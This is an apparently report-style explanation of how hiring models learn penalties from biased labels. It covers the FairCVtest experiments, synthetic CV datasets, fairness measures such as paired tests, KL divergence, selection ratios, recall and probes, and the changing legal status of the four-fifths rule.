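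Each CV in the 2020 dataset contains twelve numbers for the applicant's education, availability, previous experience, recommendation letter (whether there is one) and level in each of eight languages. Peña and colleagues based the education levels on US census figures without distinguishing by gender or ethnicity, so a woman's CV was as likely as a man's to show a given degree. Each CV also has a gender, one of three ethnic groups (Asian, Black or white) and a photograph of a real face that matches both.

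The merit-only score is a weighted sum of the competencies plus a little noise:

mᵢ = Σₖ αₖ·xᵢₖ + εᵢ

Here xᵢₖ is applicant i's value for competency k, and αₖ is that competency's weight, which the researchers set by hand after consulting a recruitment expert. The noise εᵢ comes from a narrow bell curve, so two applicants with identical competencies can receive slightly different scores. All scores lie between 0 and 1. The formula does not include group, and the competencies have the same distribution in every group, so the distribution of merit-only scores is also the same across groups, apart from chance differences.

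Peña and colleagues produced the penalised scores by applying a "penalty factor" to members of one group. They did not publish its size in the 2020 paper, the 2023 extension, or Peña, Serna and colleagues (2020), *FairCVtest Demo*, which describes an interactive version where users choose the amount of bias. *Symbolic AI for XAI* (Ortega, Fierrez and colleagues, 2020), a study of the same data that shares two authors with the original paper, reports that the gender-biased scores add 0.2 for men and nothing for women. In the notation used here, δ is therefore 0.2, a fifth of the whole scale. Raising men's scores produces the same gap and ranking as lowering women's by the same amount.

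For ethnicity, Ortega and colleagues give additions of 0, 0.15 and 0.3 for groups 1, 2 and 3. In FairCVtest's own results, however, group 1 comes out ahead and group 3 last, so Ortega and colleagues may have numbered the groups in the opposite order. The equal spacing fits the 2023 description of the data, in which one ethnic group receives the penalty, another a bonus of the same size, and the third keeps its merit-only scores.

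Ortega and colleagues also found that the penalised scores do not exactly follow a fixed deduction. They used an algorithm called PRIDE to rewrite the scoring as a list of if–then rules. When the scores contained the gender penalty, gender became more prominent in the rules, as expected, but so did two of the competencies, one of them a language. The dataset's creators confirmed that they had added a random disturbance linking these inputs to gender in the biased scores, to imitate social patterns. The two competencies carried little weight in the final scores, so sᵢ = mᵢ − δ·aᵢ is still a good approximation.

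### Four models, two sets of labels

Peña and colleagues used 19,200 of the CVs for training and kept 4,800 for testing, with gender and ethnic group balanced in both parts. They trained four versions of a recruitment model, each a network with two hidden layers of ten units that learned by reducing the average absolute error. The versions differ only in their labels and in the inputs the network receives besides the competencies.

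All four models received the applicant's competencies. The control model also received gender and learned from merit-only scores. The other three learned from penalised scores. One of them also received gender, another received only the competencies, and the last also received a face embedding. The embedding came from ResNet-50, an image network pre-trained to recognise individual people, not to tell men from women. An extra layer compressed its 2,048 output numbers to 20.

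The researchers ranked the 4,800 test CVs by predicted score and counted the men and women in the top 100. They also calculated the KL divergence between men's and women's predicted scores, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. They then repeated the analysis with the ethnicity penalty. The table includes a fifth model, which received a face embedding treated to remove the group information.

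| Labels | Inputs besides competencies | KL divergence by gender | Men in the top 100 | Ethnic groups 1, 2 and 3 in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merit-only (control) | Group membership | near 0 | 51% | 33%, 34%, 33% |
| Penalised | Group membership | 0.452 | 87% | 90%, 9%, 1% |
| Penalised | None | near 0 | 50% | 32%, 34%, 34% |
| Penalised | Face embedding | 0.171 | 77% | 53%, 31%, 16% |
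| Penalised | Treated face embedding | near 0 | 50% | 35%, 30%, 35% |

The control and the other model that received gender had the same CVs, network and inputs, so the change in labels must have caused the rise in the share of men on the shortlist from 51 to 87 per cent. An employer with only the second model could not draw that conclusion, because the men in the pool might have been better qualified. The control also shows that a model can receive an applicant's gender without becoming biased if its labels contain no penalty.

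Chance alone can easily move a group's share of 100 places by about five points, so 50 and 51 per cent are effectively the same. The shares of 77 and 87 per cent are far outside that range.

The face model passed on much of the penalty, though less than the model that received gender directly. Its loss function suggests a way to interpret the difference. The labels contain little noise, so a model trained with absolute error should deduct nearly the full penalty from anyone whose inputs suggest a woman, and very little from anyone else. Suppose the face model did so and guessed gender correctly for a share g of the applicants. The men's share of its top 100 would then be about

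0.87·g + 0.13·(1 − g)

which equals 0.77 when g is about 0.86. This is a rough inference, since Peña and colleagues did not report how accurately the network could tell men from women in 2020.

The ethnicity results show the same pattern, with a larger drop. The top group's share fell from 90 per cent when the model received ethnicity directly to 53 per cent when it relied on the face. The compressed embedding probably revealed ethnic group less reliably than gender, at least to a network this small.

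Of the three original models trained on penalised scores, the fairest was the one that received competencies alone, and it had the highest error against those scores on the test CVs. The face model had a lower error, and the model that received gender had the lowest. An employer who chose the model that best reproduced past scores would therefore have picked the model that received gender, which had 13 women in its top 100.

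### Why withholding gender worked here

Dropping the gender field removed the penalty's effect on the ranking completely, unlike in the experiments on real applications, because Peña and colleagues generated the competencies independently of gender. The probability q(x) that a CV belongs to a woman is therefore one half whatever its contents. Without the gender field, the model could only deduct the same amount from every CV, which left the ranking unchanged. This even deduction also explains the high error, since the model's scores were too low for men and too high for women compared with the penalised labels.

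Real CVs may contain other clues to gender, and Isley and colleagues recovered gender almost perfectly from real applications. Peña and colleagues note that biased labels matter little if nothing in the input correlates with the bias, but that a developer can't always be sure of this. As a test of the mechanism, the 50 per cent result confirms that a model needs some clue to group membership before it can penalise a group. It gives no reason to think that deleting the gender field from a real CV would be enough to prevent the penalty.

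For the fifth model, Peña and colleagues left the labels alone and removed the clue from the face embedding. They used SensitiveNets, a method that some of the same researchers had developed to protect privacy in face recognition. It trains a detector to guess a sensitive attribute from the embedding, then adds a term to the loss that depends on the detector's output. In the 2023 paper the term for gender is

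Δ = log(1 + |0.9 − P(male | x)|)

where P(male | x) is the probability that the detector assigns to "male". The term is zero when the detector gives 0.9 for every face. The particular value matters less than the fact that men and women have the same target, since a detector that gives everyone the same answer has learned nothing from the embedding. After this treatment men's share of the top 100 fell from 77 to 50 per cent, although the labels were just as biased as before. Group 1's share fell from 53 to 35 per cent.

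No model in the 2020 design received both merit-only labels and a face embedding, so the face model has no control of its own. The experiment therefore did not test whether a face would change the ranking when the labels depend only on competencies, though it's hard to see why it would.

### The 2023 extension with biographies

In *Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning*, Peña, Serna and colleagues (2023) gave each CV a name, an occupation and a short biography of a real person, taken from a collection of online biographies. They matched the biographies to the CVs by gender but not by ethnic group. Each biography comes in two versions, the original and one without explicit signs of gender such as names and pronouns.

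They also reduced the eight languages to three, leaving seven competencies, and added a number for how well the applicant's professional sector suits the job. The merit-only score includes this number. The researchers chose each sector's number arbitrarily and kept each sector balanced by gender, so the number does not favour men or women.

The 2023 experiment compares three models, none of which receives gender or ethnicity as an input. The control model and the penalised model use the competencies, the ordinary face embedding and the original biography, and differ only in their labels. The third model also learns from penalised scores, but uses the treated face embedding and the biography without signs of gender. The network is larger than in 2020 and includes a component that processes the biographies word by word.

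This time the shortlist was the top 1,000 of the 4,800 test CVs. The researchers also trained probes to predict gender and ethnicity from the values in the first layer after the network combines its inputs. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time for gender and 33 per cent for ethnicity. The probe figures in the tables come from a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier.

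| Gender experiment | KL divergence | Men in the top 1,000 | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merit-only labels (control) | 0.019 | 51.9% | 65.0% |
| Penalised labels | 0.320 | 72.9% | 89.5% |
| Penalised labels, group information removed | close to the control | 52.8% | 54.1% |

| Ethnicity experiment | Average KL divergence | Groups 1, 2 and 3 in the top 1,000 | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
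| Merit-only labels (control) | 0.023 | 34.2%, 35.0%, 30.8% | 54.1% |
| Penalised labels | 0.178 | 50.8%, 30.4%, 18.8% | 76.4% |
| Penalised labels, group information removed | 0.061 | 36.7%, 32.7%, 30.6% | 48.9% |

The penalty in the labels moved 210 of the 1,000 places from women to men. It lowered the selection ratio (here, women selected divided by men selected) from 0.93 to 0.37. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

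Men's share is lower than the 77 per cent of the 2020 face model, even though the KL divergence is nearly twice as large, because the shortlist is longer. It contains the top 1,000 test CVs, about 21 per cent of the total, while the 2020 shortlist contains the top 100, about 2 per cent. A given gap between two groups has more effect on who gets in when selection is stricter, so shares from the two papers are not directly comparable.

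The probes provide direct evidence that biased labels teach a network to detect group membership. Jones and colleagues had found an association across different medical datasets, whereas here only the labels changed and the applicants, faces, biographies and network design stayed the same. The probes' accuracy for gender rose from 65.0 per cent with unbiased labels to 89.5 per cent with biased ones. The unbiased result shows that some information about gender remains in the network even when it is useless for predicting the score.

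Removing the group information brought the gender probe's accuracy close to chance. Two of the three probe accuracies for this model match the control's ethnicity accuracies to two decimal places, so one pair may be a copying error. Men's share of the shortlist was within one percentage point of the control. But the researchers removed the information from the face and the biography at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much each step contributed. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys later predicted gender with 75 to 80 per cent accuracy from FairCVdb inputs that included the edited biographies, so this network seems to have missed clues left in the text.

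### Did the competencies reveal ethnicity?

For ethnicity, the treated model kept a KL divergence of 0.061, well above the control's 0.023. Peña and colleagues explain that they had treated only the face, and that the competencies were a "soft proxy" that partly revealed an applicant's ethnic group. Some information about ethnicity was still reaching the network, since the probe's accuracy was 48.9 per cent, against 33 per cent for guessing.

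Other results on the same testbed make this explanation doubtful. In 2020, the model that used only competencies divided its top 100 almost equally among the ethnic groups, despite the penalised labels. Swati, Roy and Ntoutsi (2024), in *Exploring Fusion Techniques in Multimodal AI-Based Recruitment*, trained separate models on the tabular data, the text and the images, using the version of FairCVdb with biographies. Their tabular model gave the ethnic groups closely aligned scores even when its labels contained the ethnicity penalty. However, it also tended to score everyone too low, so it may have been too crude to pick up a weak signal of ethnicity. The other obvious possibility is that the treated face embedding retained some information about ethnicity. A probe trained on the competencies alone could distinguish these explanations, but Peña and colleagues do not report one.

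Part of the remaining imbalance isn't a learned penalty. Group 3 received 30.6 per cent of the places from the treated model, below an equal share of 33.3 per cent, but it received only 30.8 per cent from the control model, whose training labels contained no penalty against the group. The control's shortfall must come from chance or from that model's own errors. Without a control, an auditor could mistake the treated model's shortfall for a remnant of the penalty.

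Swati and colleagues' image model is an extreme case because it receives no information about competencies. In these data, faces are unrelated to merit, so the first term in the formula ŷ(x) = E[m | x] − δ·q(x) is the same for everyone. With merit-only labels, the model gave nearly all applicants a score between 0.39 and 0.44. With penalised labels, it showed the most extreme bias of the three single-source models, favouring men in the gender experiment and white over Black applicants in the ethnicity experiment. Group membership was the only information in a photograph that helped predict the labels. The text model favoured men but showed no such bias by ethnicity, as expected, because the biographies were matched to the CVs by gender alone.

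Swati and colleagues trained one network on all the inputs and compared it with a system that combined the decisions of three separate models. The combined decisions were less accurate and, with penalised labels, differed more between groups. The researchers suggest that each separate model learns its own bias and that these biases add up. In the gender experiment, the tabular model alone did better than both the single network and the combined system.

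### How far the results carry over to real hiring

FairCVtest gives unusually clear causal evidence because its creators know the penalty and can train a control model without it, neither of which is possible with records of real hiring decisions. However, the simplifications that make the evidence clear also limit how well it can show the size of the effect in practice.

One limitation is the size of the penalty. If each group's scores follow a bell curve, men would have to be about three-quarters of a standard deviation ahead to take 87 per cent of the top 100 places. Bertrand and Mullainathan's callback rates, converted in the same way, give a gap of just over a fifth of a standard deviation between applicants with white and African-American names. Injecting a penalty of that size would give the favoured group roughly 63 of the top 100 places, even if the model received group membership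 directly. This rough calculation suggests that the most striking figures in the 2020 table exaggerate what a model would learn from typical recruiters.

The penalty is also nearly the same for every member of the group, so the testbed has nothing like the age experiment's flipped labels or its heavier penalty on older women. Peña and colleagues planned to add biases that vary from person to person, and repeated the plan in 2023. Without such biases, the testbed's results apply most directly to fixed deductions like the one at St George's.

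The merit formula also makes the task easier than real hiring. It is a weighted sum of a few numbers, all of which the network receives, so it is simple to learn, and the penalty and a little noise account for almost all the remaining variation in the scores. Human scores vary far more unpredictably, which makes a penalty harder to learn from a limited number of examples.

The CVs combine unrelated parts. Peña and colleagues matched the biographies to the CVs only by gender, so a professor's biography may come with a low education score. This independence makes the comparisons clean, but in a real application the same sentence often contains both evidence of competence and clues to group membership, as in a line about running a women's engineering society. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys also warn that real CVs are noisier and contain a wider and less predictable range of such clues.

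### A set of CVs modelled on real ones

Saldivar, Gatzioura and Castillo (2025), in *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools*, started instead with real CVs. Between June 2023 and May 2024 they asked workers and job-seekers in the European Economic Area and Switzerland to donate their CVs, along with details such as age, gender, religion and disability. They received 1,211 CVs and used 948. After removing personal details, they built a generator that recombines education, jobs and skills from donors with similar characteristics.

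The generator first sets the number of entries in each section, based on the donated CVs. It then selects related degrees and jobs in a plausible order and adds the skills that most often go with them. It produced 2,218 CVs, which a research assistant rated for coherence. Rejecting the incoherent ones, such as those with career paths that made little sense, left 1,730 CVs in six job sectors. To test how realistic they were, Saldivar and colleagues asked 300 online workers to tell real CVs from synthetic ones. The workers were right 53 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing.

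These CVs have no names or photographs, so any clue to a person's group must come from their education, work or skills. The generator draws on donors who share the requested characteristic, so differences between women's and men's careers in sales, for example, can carry over into the synthetic CVs. FairCVdb excludes such differences from its competencies by design.

To protect the donors, the researchers generated CVs only for combinations of characteristics that more than 20 donated CVs shared, so each synthetic CV has just one demographic attribute. No CV can represent a woman over 40, for example, so the dataset can't be used to study a penalty that depends on age and gender together. Only 270 of the CVs specify gender, which may be enough to test a finished model but is far fewer than the 19,200 CVs that Peña and colleagues used for training.

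Saldivar and colleagues also do not describe any merit-only or penalised scores, so anyone running an injection experiment on their CVs would first have to decide how much each degree, job and skill is worth. That is harder than weighting the competencies in FairCVdb, because when women and men have different careers, the weights alone can create a gap between their scores before anyone adds a penalty.

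## Measures of a learned penalty and what each can miss

Peña and colleagues reported the penalty in FairCVtest as a KL divergence, a share of a shortlist and a probe's accuracy. Isley and colleagues reported theirs as a gap in points between two versions of a file. These measures are not interchangeable, because a model can give men and women equal shares of a shortlist and still mark down every woman.

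### The average gap in a paired test

For n files and a model h, the average gap in a paired test is

gap = (1/n) Σ [h(male version of file i) − h(female version of file i)]

Each file is compared with itself, so the result, unlike a difference between the two groups' average scores, doesn't depend on whether the men or the women in the pool are better qualified. The gap is in the model's own units, so a two-point gap may be large or small. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the predicted scores makes results from different models easier to compare.

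An average can hide a penalty against a group in one job if the model favors the same group in another. Suppose a model takes three points off women who apply for engineering jobs and adds three points for women who apply for nursing jobs. If half of the files are for each kind of job, the average gap is zero. Testers should also report the gap for each job.

A paired test can also show a gap of zero because of how a system handles text. Isley and colleagues made neutral versions of their applications, with "they" in place of "he" or "she" and a placeholder in place of the name. If a system makes these changes to every application before scoring it, the male and female versions become identical and get the same score. Yet a classifier could still predict the applicant's gender from embeddings of the neutral text with an AUC of 81.3 per cent. A model trained on penalised scores can use the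 remaining clues to gender, and the paired test can't detect this because both versions contain the same clues.

The test also misses a penalty that works through qualifications because, like years out of work, they are the same in both versions. In another experiment, Isley and colleagues raised the scores of applicants who had majored in business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men, and lowered everyone else's. Models restricted to criteria that admissions officers consider relevant had a paired gap close to zero. But as the advantage given to those majors grew, the models selected applicants whom the officers had originally scored lower.

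### KL divergence between the groups' scores

The KL divergence compares the whole distribution of men's predicted scores with the whole distribution of women's. To calculate it, divide the scale into bands and find the share of men, p, and the share of women, q, in each band b:

KL = Σ p(b) · ln[p(b)/q(b)]

If both distributions are bell curves with the same spread, and their averages are d standard deviations apart, the KL divergence is d²/2. Doubling the gap from 0.5 to 1 standard deviation raises it from 0.125 to 0.5. The KL divergence therefore exaggerates differences between models. The 0.320 that Peña and colleagues found in their 2023 gender experiment is about 2.6 times 0.125, but it corresponds to a gap of 0.8 standard deviations, which is only 1.6 times as large as a gap of 0.5.

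The number is never negative, so it doesn't show which group scores higher. It can also be above zero when the averages are equal, if one group's scores are more spread out. When the spreads differ, the result depends on which group supplies p and which supplies q, so researchers need to state their choice, as Peña and colleagues do.

Chance alone also produces a positive value. With B bands and groups of n₁ and n₂ people from the same distribution, the expected result is roughly

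(B − 1)/2 · (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

With 50 bands and 2,400 people in each group, the value expected by chance is about 0.02. The FairCVtest control model's value of 0.019 may therefore reflect no real difference between men and women. A simple way to find the chance level is to shuffle the group labels among the test applicants many times and recalculate the measure each time.

Employers mostly care about the top of the ranking, which is only a small part of the score distributions that KL divergence compares. In their 2025 study of language models, Peña and colleagues used BERT, a 2018 language model, to train a scoring model on penalised labels. The KL divergence between men's and women's scores was 0.310, and men took 69.4 per cent of the top 500 places. Two bell curves with that divergence would have given men about 81 per cent, so much of the difference must lie further down the ranking.

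### Top-k share and selection ratio

The *top-k share* is the proportion of the k highest-ranked candidates who belong to a given group. The *selection ratio* compares the groups' chances of getting in:

selection ratio = (selected members ÷ all members of the less-selected group) / (selected members ÷ all members of the more-selected group)

When the groups are the same size, this is one group's number of places divided by the other's. Both figures describe what applicants experience, but they depend heavily on the length of the shortlist.

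In a hypothetical pool, two groups of 2,400 applicants are equally competent, but a model marks one group down by half a standard deviation. Each group's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread. The KL divergence between the two score distributions is 0.125, and a complete paired test would find a gap of 0.5 standard deviations. Neither figure depends on how many people the employer selects.

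| Shortlist, out of 4,800 | Favoured group's share | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3,600 | 55.2% | 0.81 |
| Top 2,400 | 59.9% | 0.67 |
| Top 1,000 | 66.8% | 0.50 |
| Top 500 | 70.8% | 0.41 |
| Top 100 | 77.4% | 0.29 |
| Top 10 | 83.5% | 0.20 |

The same penalty looks larger when the shortlist is shorter, because a bell curve falls proportionally faster further from its centre, and the penalised group's centre is further from the cut-off. Among applicants right at the cut-off, the favoured group outnumbers the other by about 1.5 to 1 for a shortlist of 1,000 and almost 3 to 1 for a shortlist of 100.

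A model with 67 per cent men in its top 1,000 is therefore no fairer than one with 77 per cent men in its top 100. A company could make its product look better by quoting the ratio for the top half of applicants, 0.67, instead of the 0.29 for the top 100. Researchers can report results at several cut-offs or, if the scores roughly follow a bell curve, convert each share back into a gap in standard deviations.

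Short lists also vary more by chance. If a model has no penalty and the groups are equal, the number of women in the top 100 has a standard deviation of about five, so it will be between about 40 and 60 in 19 cases out of 20. For a top 1,000 drawn from 4,800 applicants, the range is 47 to 53 per cent. Smaller groups make the problem worse, as Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys point out for combinations such as gender and ethnicity. With six equal groups, a group that should get about 17 of the top 100 places could get 10 or 24 by chance.

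For example, they trained scoring models on biographies without explicit signs of gender, using different text embeddings. The model with the lowest KL divergence, 0.012, had a selection ratio of 0.695 in its top 100, while another with a divergence of 0.025 had a ratio of 0.923. The two measures rank the models' fairness in opposite order, but the difference in selection ratio is well within the range of chance. The ratios correspond to splits of 59 to 41 and 52 to 48, a difference of seven places.

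Even with a large sample, equal shares don't prove there is no penalty. Suppose the women in the pool are better qualified than the men by half a standard deviation, and the model takes exactly that much off their scores. Men and women then have identical distributions of predicted scores, so the KL divergence is zero and the selection ratio is 1 at every cut-off, even though the model has lowered every woman's score.

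### Recall of the best candidates

*Recall* measures how many of the people who deserve a place get one. The researcher ranks the applicants by merit-only score, takes the best k, and checks which of them the model also puts in its top k. For each group,

recall = (members in both top-k lists) / (members in the merit-only top k)

Comparing recall between the groups reveals the hidden penalty in the last example. By merit, the top 1,000 would contain 668 women and 332 men. The model selects 500 of each, so its recall is 100 per cent for men and 75 per cent for women. Like shares, recall depends on the cut-off. When the groups are equally competent and the penalty is the same size, recall for the penalised group is 66 per cent in a top 1,000 and 45 per cent in a top 100.

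In their 2025 experiment, Peña and colleagues found that the BERT model trained on merit-only scores recovered 76.8 per cent of the best men and 79.6 per cent of the best women. After training on penalised scores, it recovered 87.6 per cent of the men and 54.8 per cent of the women. Overall recall fell from 78.2 to 71.2 per cent, so the employer lost good candidates too. The model trained on merit-only scores also missed more than a fifth of the best candidates, so low recall alone may only mean that a model is inaccurate. A difference in recall between the groups suggests a penalty, especially if a control model doesn't have it.

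Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys report recall for the top 100 precisely enough to work out the number of people behind each figure. By merit, the top 100 contained 49 men and 51 women. A model that used GloVe, an older set of word embeddings, on biographies with the original names and pronouns put 81 men and 19 women in its top 100. Its top 100 included 48 of the 49 best men but only 18 of the 51 best women. The other 34 places went to 33 men and one woman who were not in the top 100 by merit.

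Recall is imprecise for such small groups, because one woman changes the result by two percentage points. More fundamentally, measuring recall requires a trustworthy score based only on merit, which employers usually lack. If they use penalised labels instead, a model gets a better result for missing the same women that the recruiters missed.

### When a low error is a bad sign

As the first FairCVtest models showed, copying the penalty lowers a model's error against penalised labels. With a penalty of 0.2, a model that predicted everyone's merit-only score perfectly would be off by 0.2 for each woman and by nothing for each man, so its average absolute error against the penalised labels would be 0.10. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys's GloVe model had an error of 0.029, the lowest of the nine models they trained on the original biographies without an adversarial step. It also had the lowest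 selection ratio of the nine, 0.235, and the largest difference in recall between men and women. They warn that the error measures how closely a model matches the biased labels, not whether its scores are correct.

A model's error against the penalised labels also depends on how well it has learned to judge merit, so a higher error does not always mean a fairer model. In one experiment, training that discourages a network from recording gender improved both measures for the model with OpenAI's large text embedding, lowering its error from 0.074 to 0.031 and raising its selection ratio from 0.333 to 0.449. The remedy is to measure the error against both the penalised labels and the merit-only scores. Isley and colleagues did this and found that models using text embeddings had a lower error against the penalised labels than models restricted to relevant criteria, but a higher error against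 the merit-only scores.

### Probe accuracy

A probe's accuracy is the share of people whose group it predicts correctly, and it needs to be compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common group. If 90 per cent of applicants are men, a probe that always answers "man" is right 90 per cent of the time without using any information from the model.

A successful probe shows that information about the group is present in the model. It doesn't show that the ranking uses it. Isley and colleagues prove a result for linear models that makes the difference exact. Suppose the model represents each file by several numbers and multiplies each number j by a coefficient αⱼ to get the score. If switching a file from female to male changes number j by sⱼ on average, then

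gap in the paired test = Σⱼ sⱼ · αⱼ

Suppose a model represents each file by two numbers, one for competence and one that is 1 for male-looking files and 0 for female-looking files. A probe can recover gender perfectly from the second number, whatever coefficient that number has in the model's score. But the gap is zero if the coefficient is zero, and men gain 0.1 if it is 0.1. This is why FairCVtest's control model could have a balanced shortlist even though a probe found some information about gender in it.

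A probe's failure to find information about the group is also weak evidence that the model lacks it. The probe may be too simple, or it may be trained on the wrong layer of the network. In 2023, Peña and colleagues tried three kinds of classifier, whose accuracy on the control model ranged from 62 to 65 per cent. Comparing probe results across models that differ only in their training labels, as in FairCVtest, is more informative than a single success or failure. A paired test or a ranking is still needed to show whether the extra information about the group lowers anyone's score.

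### How to build a valid paired test

In a paired test, if the tester changes too few cues, the model may still recognise the applicant's real gender and the measured gap will be too small. Changing too much may make the two versions differ in merit. The instructions Isley and colleagues gave their language models are a practical set of rules for creating the pairs.

| Cue | What to do | What can go wrong |
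|---|---|---|
| Name | Replace it everywhere, including in email addresses, web links and social media handles | The new name may suggest another country or social class |
| Pronouns and titles | Change those that refer to the applicant | Changing a referee's or relative's pronouns alters someone else |
| Family roles | Swap "mother" and "father", "son" and "daughter" | Employers may treat mothers and fathers differently, which is part of what the test should detect |
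| Single-sex organisations | Use the nearest equivalent, such as a fraternity for a sorority | The two may differ in prestige or selectivity |
| Occupations and interests, such as nursing, engineering or ballet | Leave them unchanged | The test will miss any penalty attached to them |

Isley and colleagues replaced the applicant's name in both versions of each file, including the version that matched the applicant's real gender. Replacing a name may make a file read less naturally, so if only one version had a substituted name, the model might respond to the awkwardness instead of gender.

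After one language model had marked the cues, a second searched for any it had missed. A conventional program confirmed that restoring the original words reproduced the original document exactly, so the language model couldn't have changed the text elsewhere. The researchers repeated the checks and repairs until fewer than 0.005 per cent of the files needed a person to look at them.

None of this proves that the two versions have equal merit, so Isley and colleagues had a language model grade both on the criteria that the admissions officers used for essays, résumés and letters, such as the clarity of the writing and the strength of a recommendation. Most of the average differences were close to zero, but some were detectable. With about 60 criteria, around three would show a detectable difference by chance. The others could mean that the rewriting changed something relevant, or that the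 grading model itself responded to gender. Having people grade a sample of the files without knowing the purpose of the test would help distinguish these explanations.

The tester should also calculate the manipulation effect to confirm that the changes worked. For Isley and colleagues' rewriting, it was 0.91. If the effect is close to zero, a small gap may reflect a weak test rather than a fair model.

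### Experiences that have no equivalent

Critics can object that some experiences are tied to a group and can't be swapped without changing the candidate. Isley and colleagues' instructions list "her pregnancy" as a phrase with no male version. A less obvious case is a woman who founded a network for female engineers at a firm with few women, because "founded a network for male engineers" would describe a different act. The Girl Scout Gold Award and the rank of Eagle Scout, which the instructions treat as equivalents, have different requirements. More generally, gender influences which schools, jobs and hobbies people choose, so a file with a few words changed may not resemble the file of any real man.

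A paired test measures whether a model scores a record differently when the signs of gender in it change. An employer has reason to care about that even if the applicant is fictitious, although the test can't show how a particular woman would have fared if she had been born a man. Some experiences, such as founding a women's network, have no equivalent to put in the other version. The tester can leave these passages out of both versions or leave those files out of the test, but the result then covers only the cues that the tester could change. Detecting a penalty on the network's founder would take other evidence, such as her group's recall.

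A control model can correct for much of the error from imperfect swaps. If changing a Gold Award to an Eagle Scout rank really does make a file slightly stronger, a model trained on merit-only scores will show that difference too. Subtracting its gap from the gap of the model trained on penalised scores removes the effect of the imperfect swap and leaves the effect of the labels. This works only in an injection experiment, where the researcher has both sets of scores. An auditor with a finished commercial model can instead run the test twice, once changing only names and pronouns and once adding the disputed swaps. If the gap barely changes, the objection to those swaps matters little in practice.

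### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold for the selection ratio is the *four-fifths rule* in American employment law. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, a selection rate below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a procedure excludes one group disproportionately, whatever the employer intended.

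The agencies meant the rule to identify procedures that deserved a closer look. According to Mondaq, an employer whose procedure had an adverse impact then had to conduct a formal study to show that the procedure was job-related. Peña and colleagues, who use the threshold in their 2025 study, likewise call it a rule of thumb that can't establish discrimination by itself. They say it suits FairCVtest because men and women there are equally qualified by design. In a real applicant pool, a low ratio could also reflect a difference in qualifications.

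The rule works poorly as a test for a learned penalty. In the worked example, the penalty passes with a ratio of 0.81 when the employer accepts three-quarters of the applicants, even though the employer rejects 33 per cent of one group and 17 per cent of the other. The same penalty fails at every shorter list length in the table. A model with no penalty can also fail, because with two equal groups, chance alone pushes the ratio for a top 100 below 0.8 more than a quarter of the time. Under the guidelines, agencies should consider statistical significance and small numbers, which partly allows for this.

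The rule's official standing changed in 2026. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits employment discrimination, including *disparate impact*, where a neutral practice disproportionately excludes a group and isn't justified by the needs of the job. On 9 June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) issued an opinion concluding that the EEOC's reading of these provisions, including the Uniform Guidelines, is unconstitutional. The Office of Personnel Management cited that opinion when it removed references to the guidelines from the federal hiring rules, effective 31 July. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, the change has limited practical impact on private employers, and federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures.

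The EEOC also plans to rescind its own interpretive parts of the guidelines. In July, the National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected a final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. By October, the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

Rescinding the guidelines would not repeal the law behind them. The EEOC states that under Title VII it can issue binding regulations only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting, so the four-fifths rule never had the force of a statute. Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), a law firm's advice to employers, argues that liability for disparate impact will outlast the guidelines. Burrows (2026) makes the same point about AI hiring tools in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*.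 Burrows chaired the EEOC and opposes the new policy, but Constangy has no obvious reason to exaggerate employers' legal risk. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts, which will have to decide how much of the older approach survives.

### A protocol for one experiment

An injection experiment can combine these measures at little extra cost, because most of them use the same two trained models.

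1. Choose the penalty δ and state it in standard deviations of the merit-only score. Fix the shortlist lengths before training, for example the top 2 per cent and the top 20 per cent.
2. Train a control model on merit-only scores and a second model on penalised scores, with the same applicants, inputs and settings. Repeat both with several random starting points to see how much the results vary.
3. Run the paired test on both models, subtract the control's gap and divide by δ. The result is the fraction of the penalty that the model passes on when the cues change.
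4. Rank the unaltered test applicants and report the KL divergence, top-k shares and selection ratios. Shuffle the group labels to find the range that chance would produce.
5. Calculate recall by group at the same cut-offs, using the merit-only scores, and measure each model's error against both sets of scores.
6. Train the same kind of probe on both models. If the paired gap is near zero but recall is still lower for the penalised group than in the control, look for clues that the paired test left unchanged, or for qualifications whose weights the penalised labels have distorted.

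## Measuring the penalty when the test labels are biased too

Several steps in that protocol need merit-only scores, which employers don't have. In practice, a developer holds out part of the old hiring records, trains a model on the rest, and compares its predictions with the held-out labels. The same recruiters scored both parts, so if they marked a group down, the test labels contain the penalty too, and a model that copies it gets a better test result.

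Calibration, another routine check, has the same weakness. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, about 20 per cent of the people it gives a 20 per cent chance of a positive label have one. In experiments with increasingly biased labels, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found that a model always stayed calibrated against the affected group's biased labels, while its calibration against the true labels got steadily worse. If the penalty were the one estimated for the oldest applicants in the age experiment, a model could predict a 13 per cent chance of a callback for some of them and match the employers' callback rate exactly, although 20 per cent of them deserved a callback.

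Developers also use the labels they set aside to choose a cut-off. When Stanley and colleagues mislabelled mammograms from the most common scanner and then chose the cut-off using equally biased labels, the network recognised only 52 per cent of that scanner's dense images. For the other two scanners, the share of dense images it recognised was about 10 percentage points lower than with a cut-off based on correct labels.

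Biased test labels can make a gap between groups look too large or too small. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) compared a network's outlines of breast tumours with reference outlines from radiologists and from an automatic tool that did worse on younger patients. The difference in accuracy between the best and worst age groups was 0.040 against the radiologists' outlines and 0.056 against the tool's, so using the tool's outlines overstated the gap by 40 per cent.

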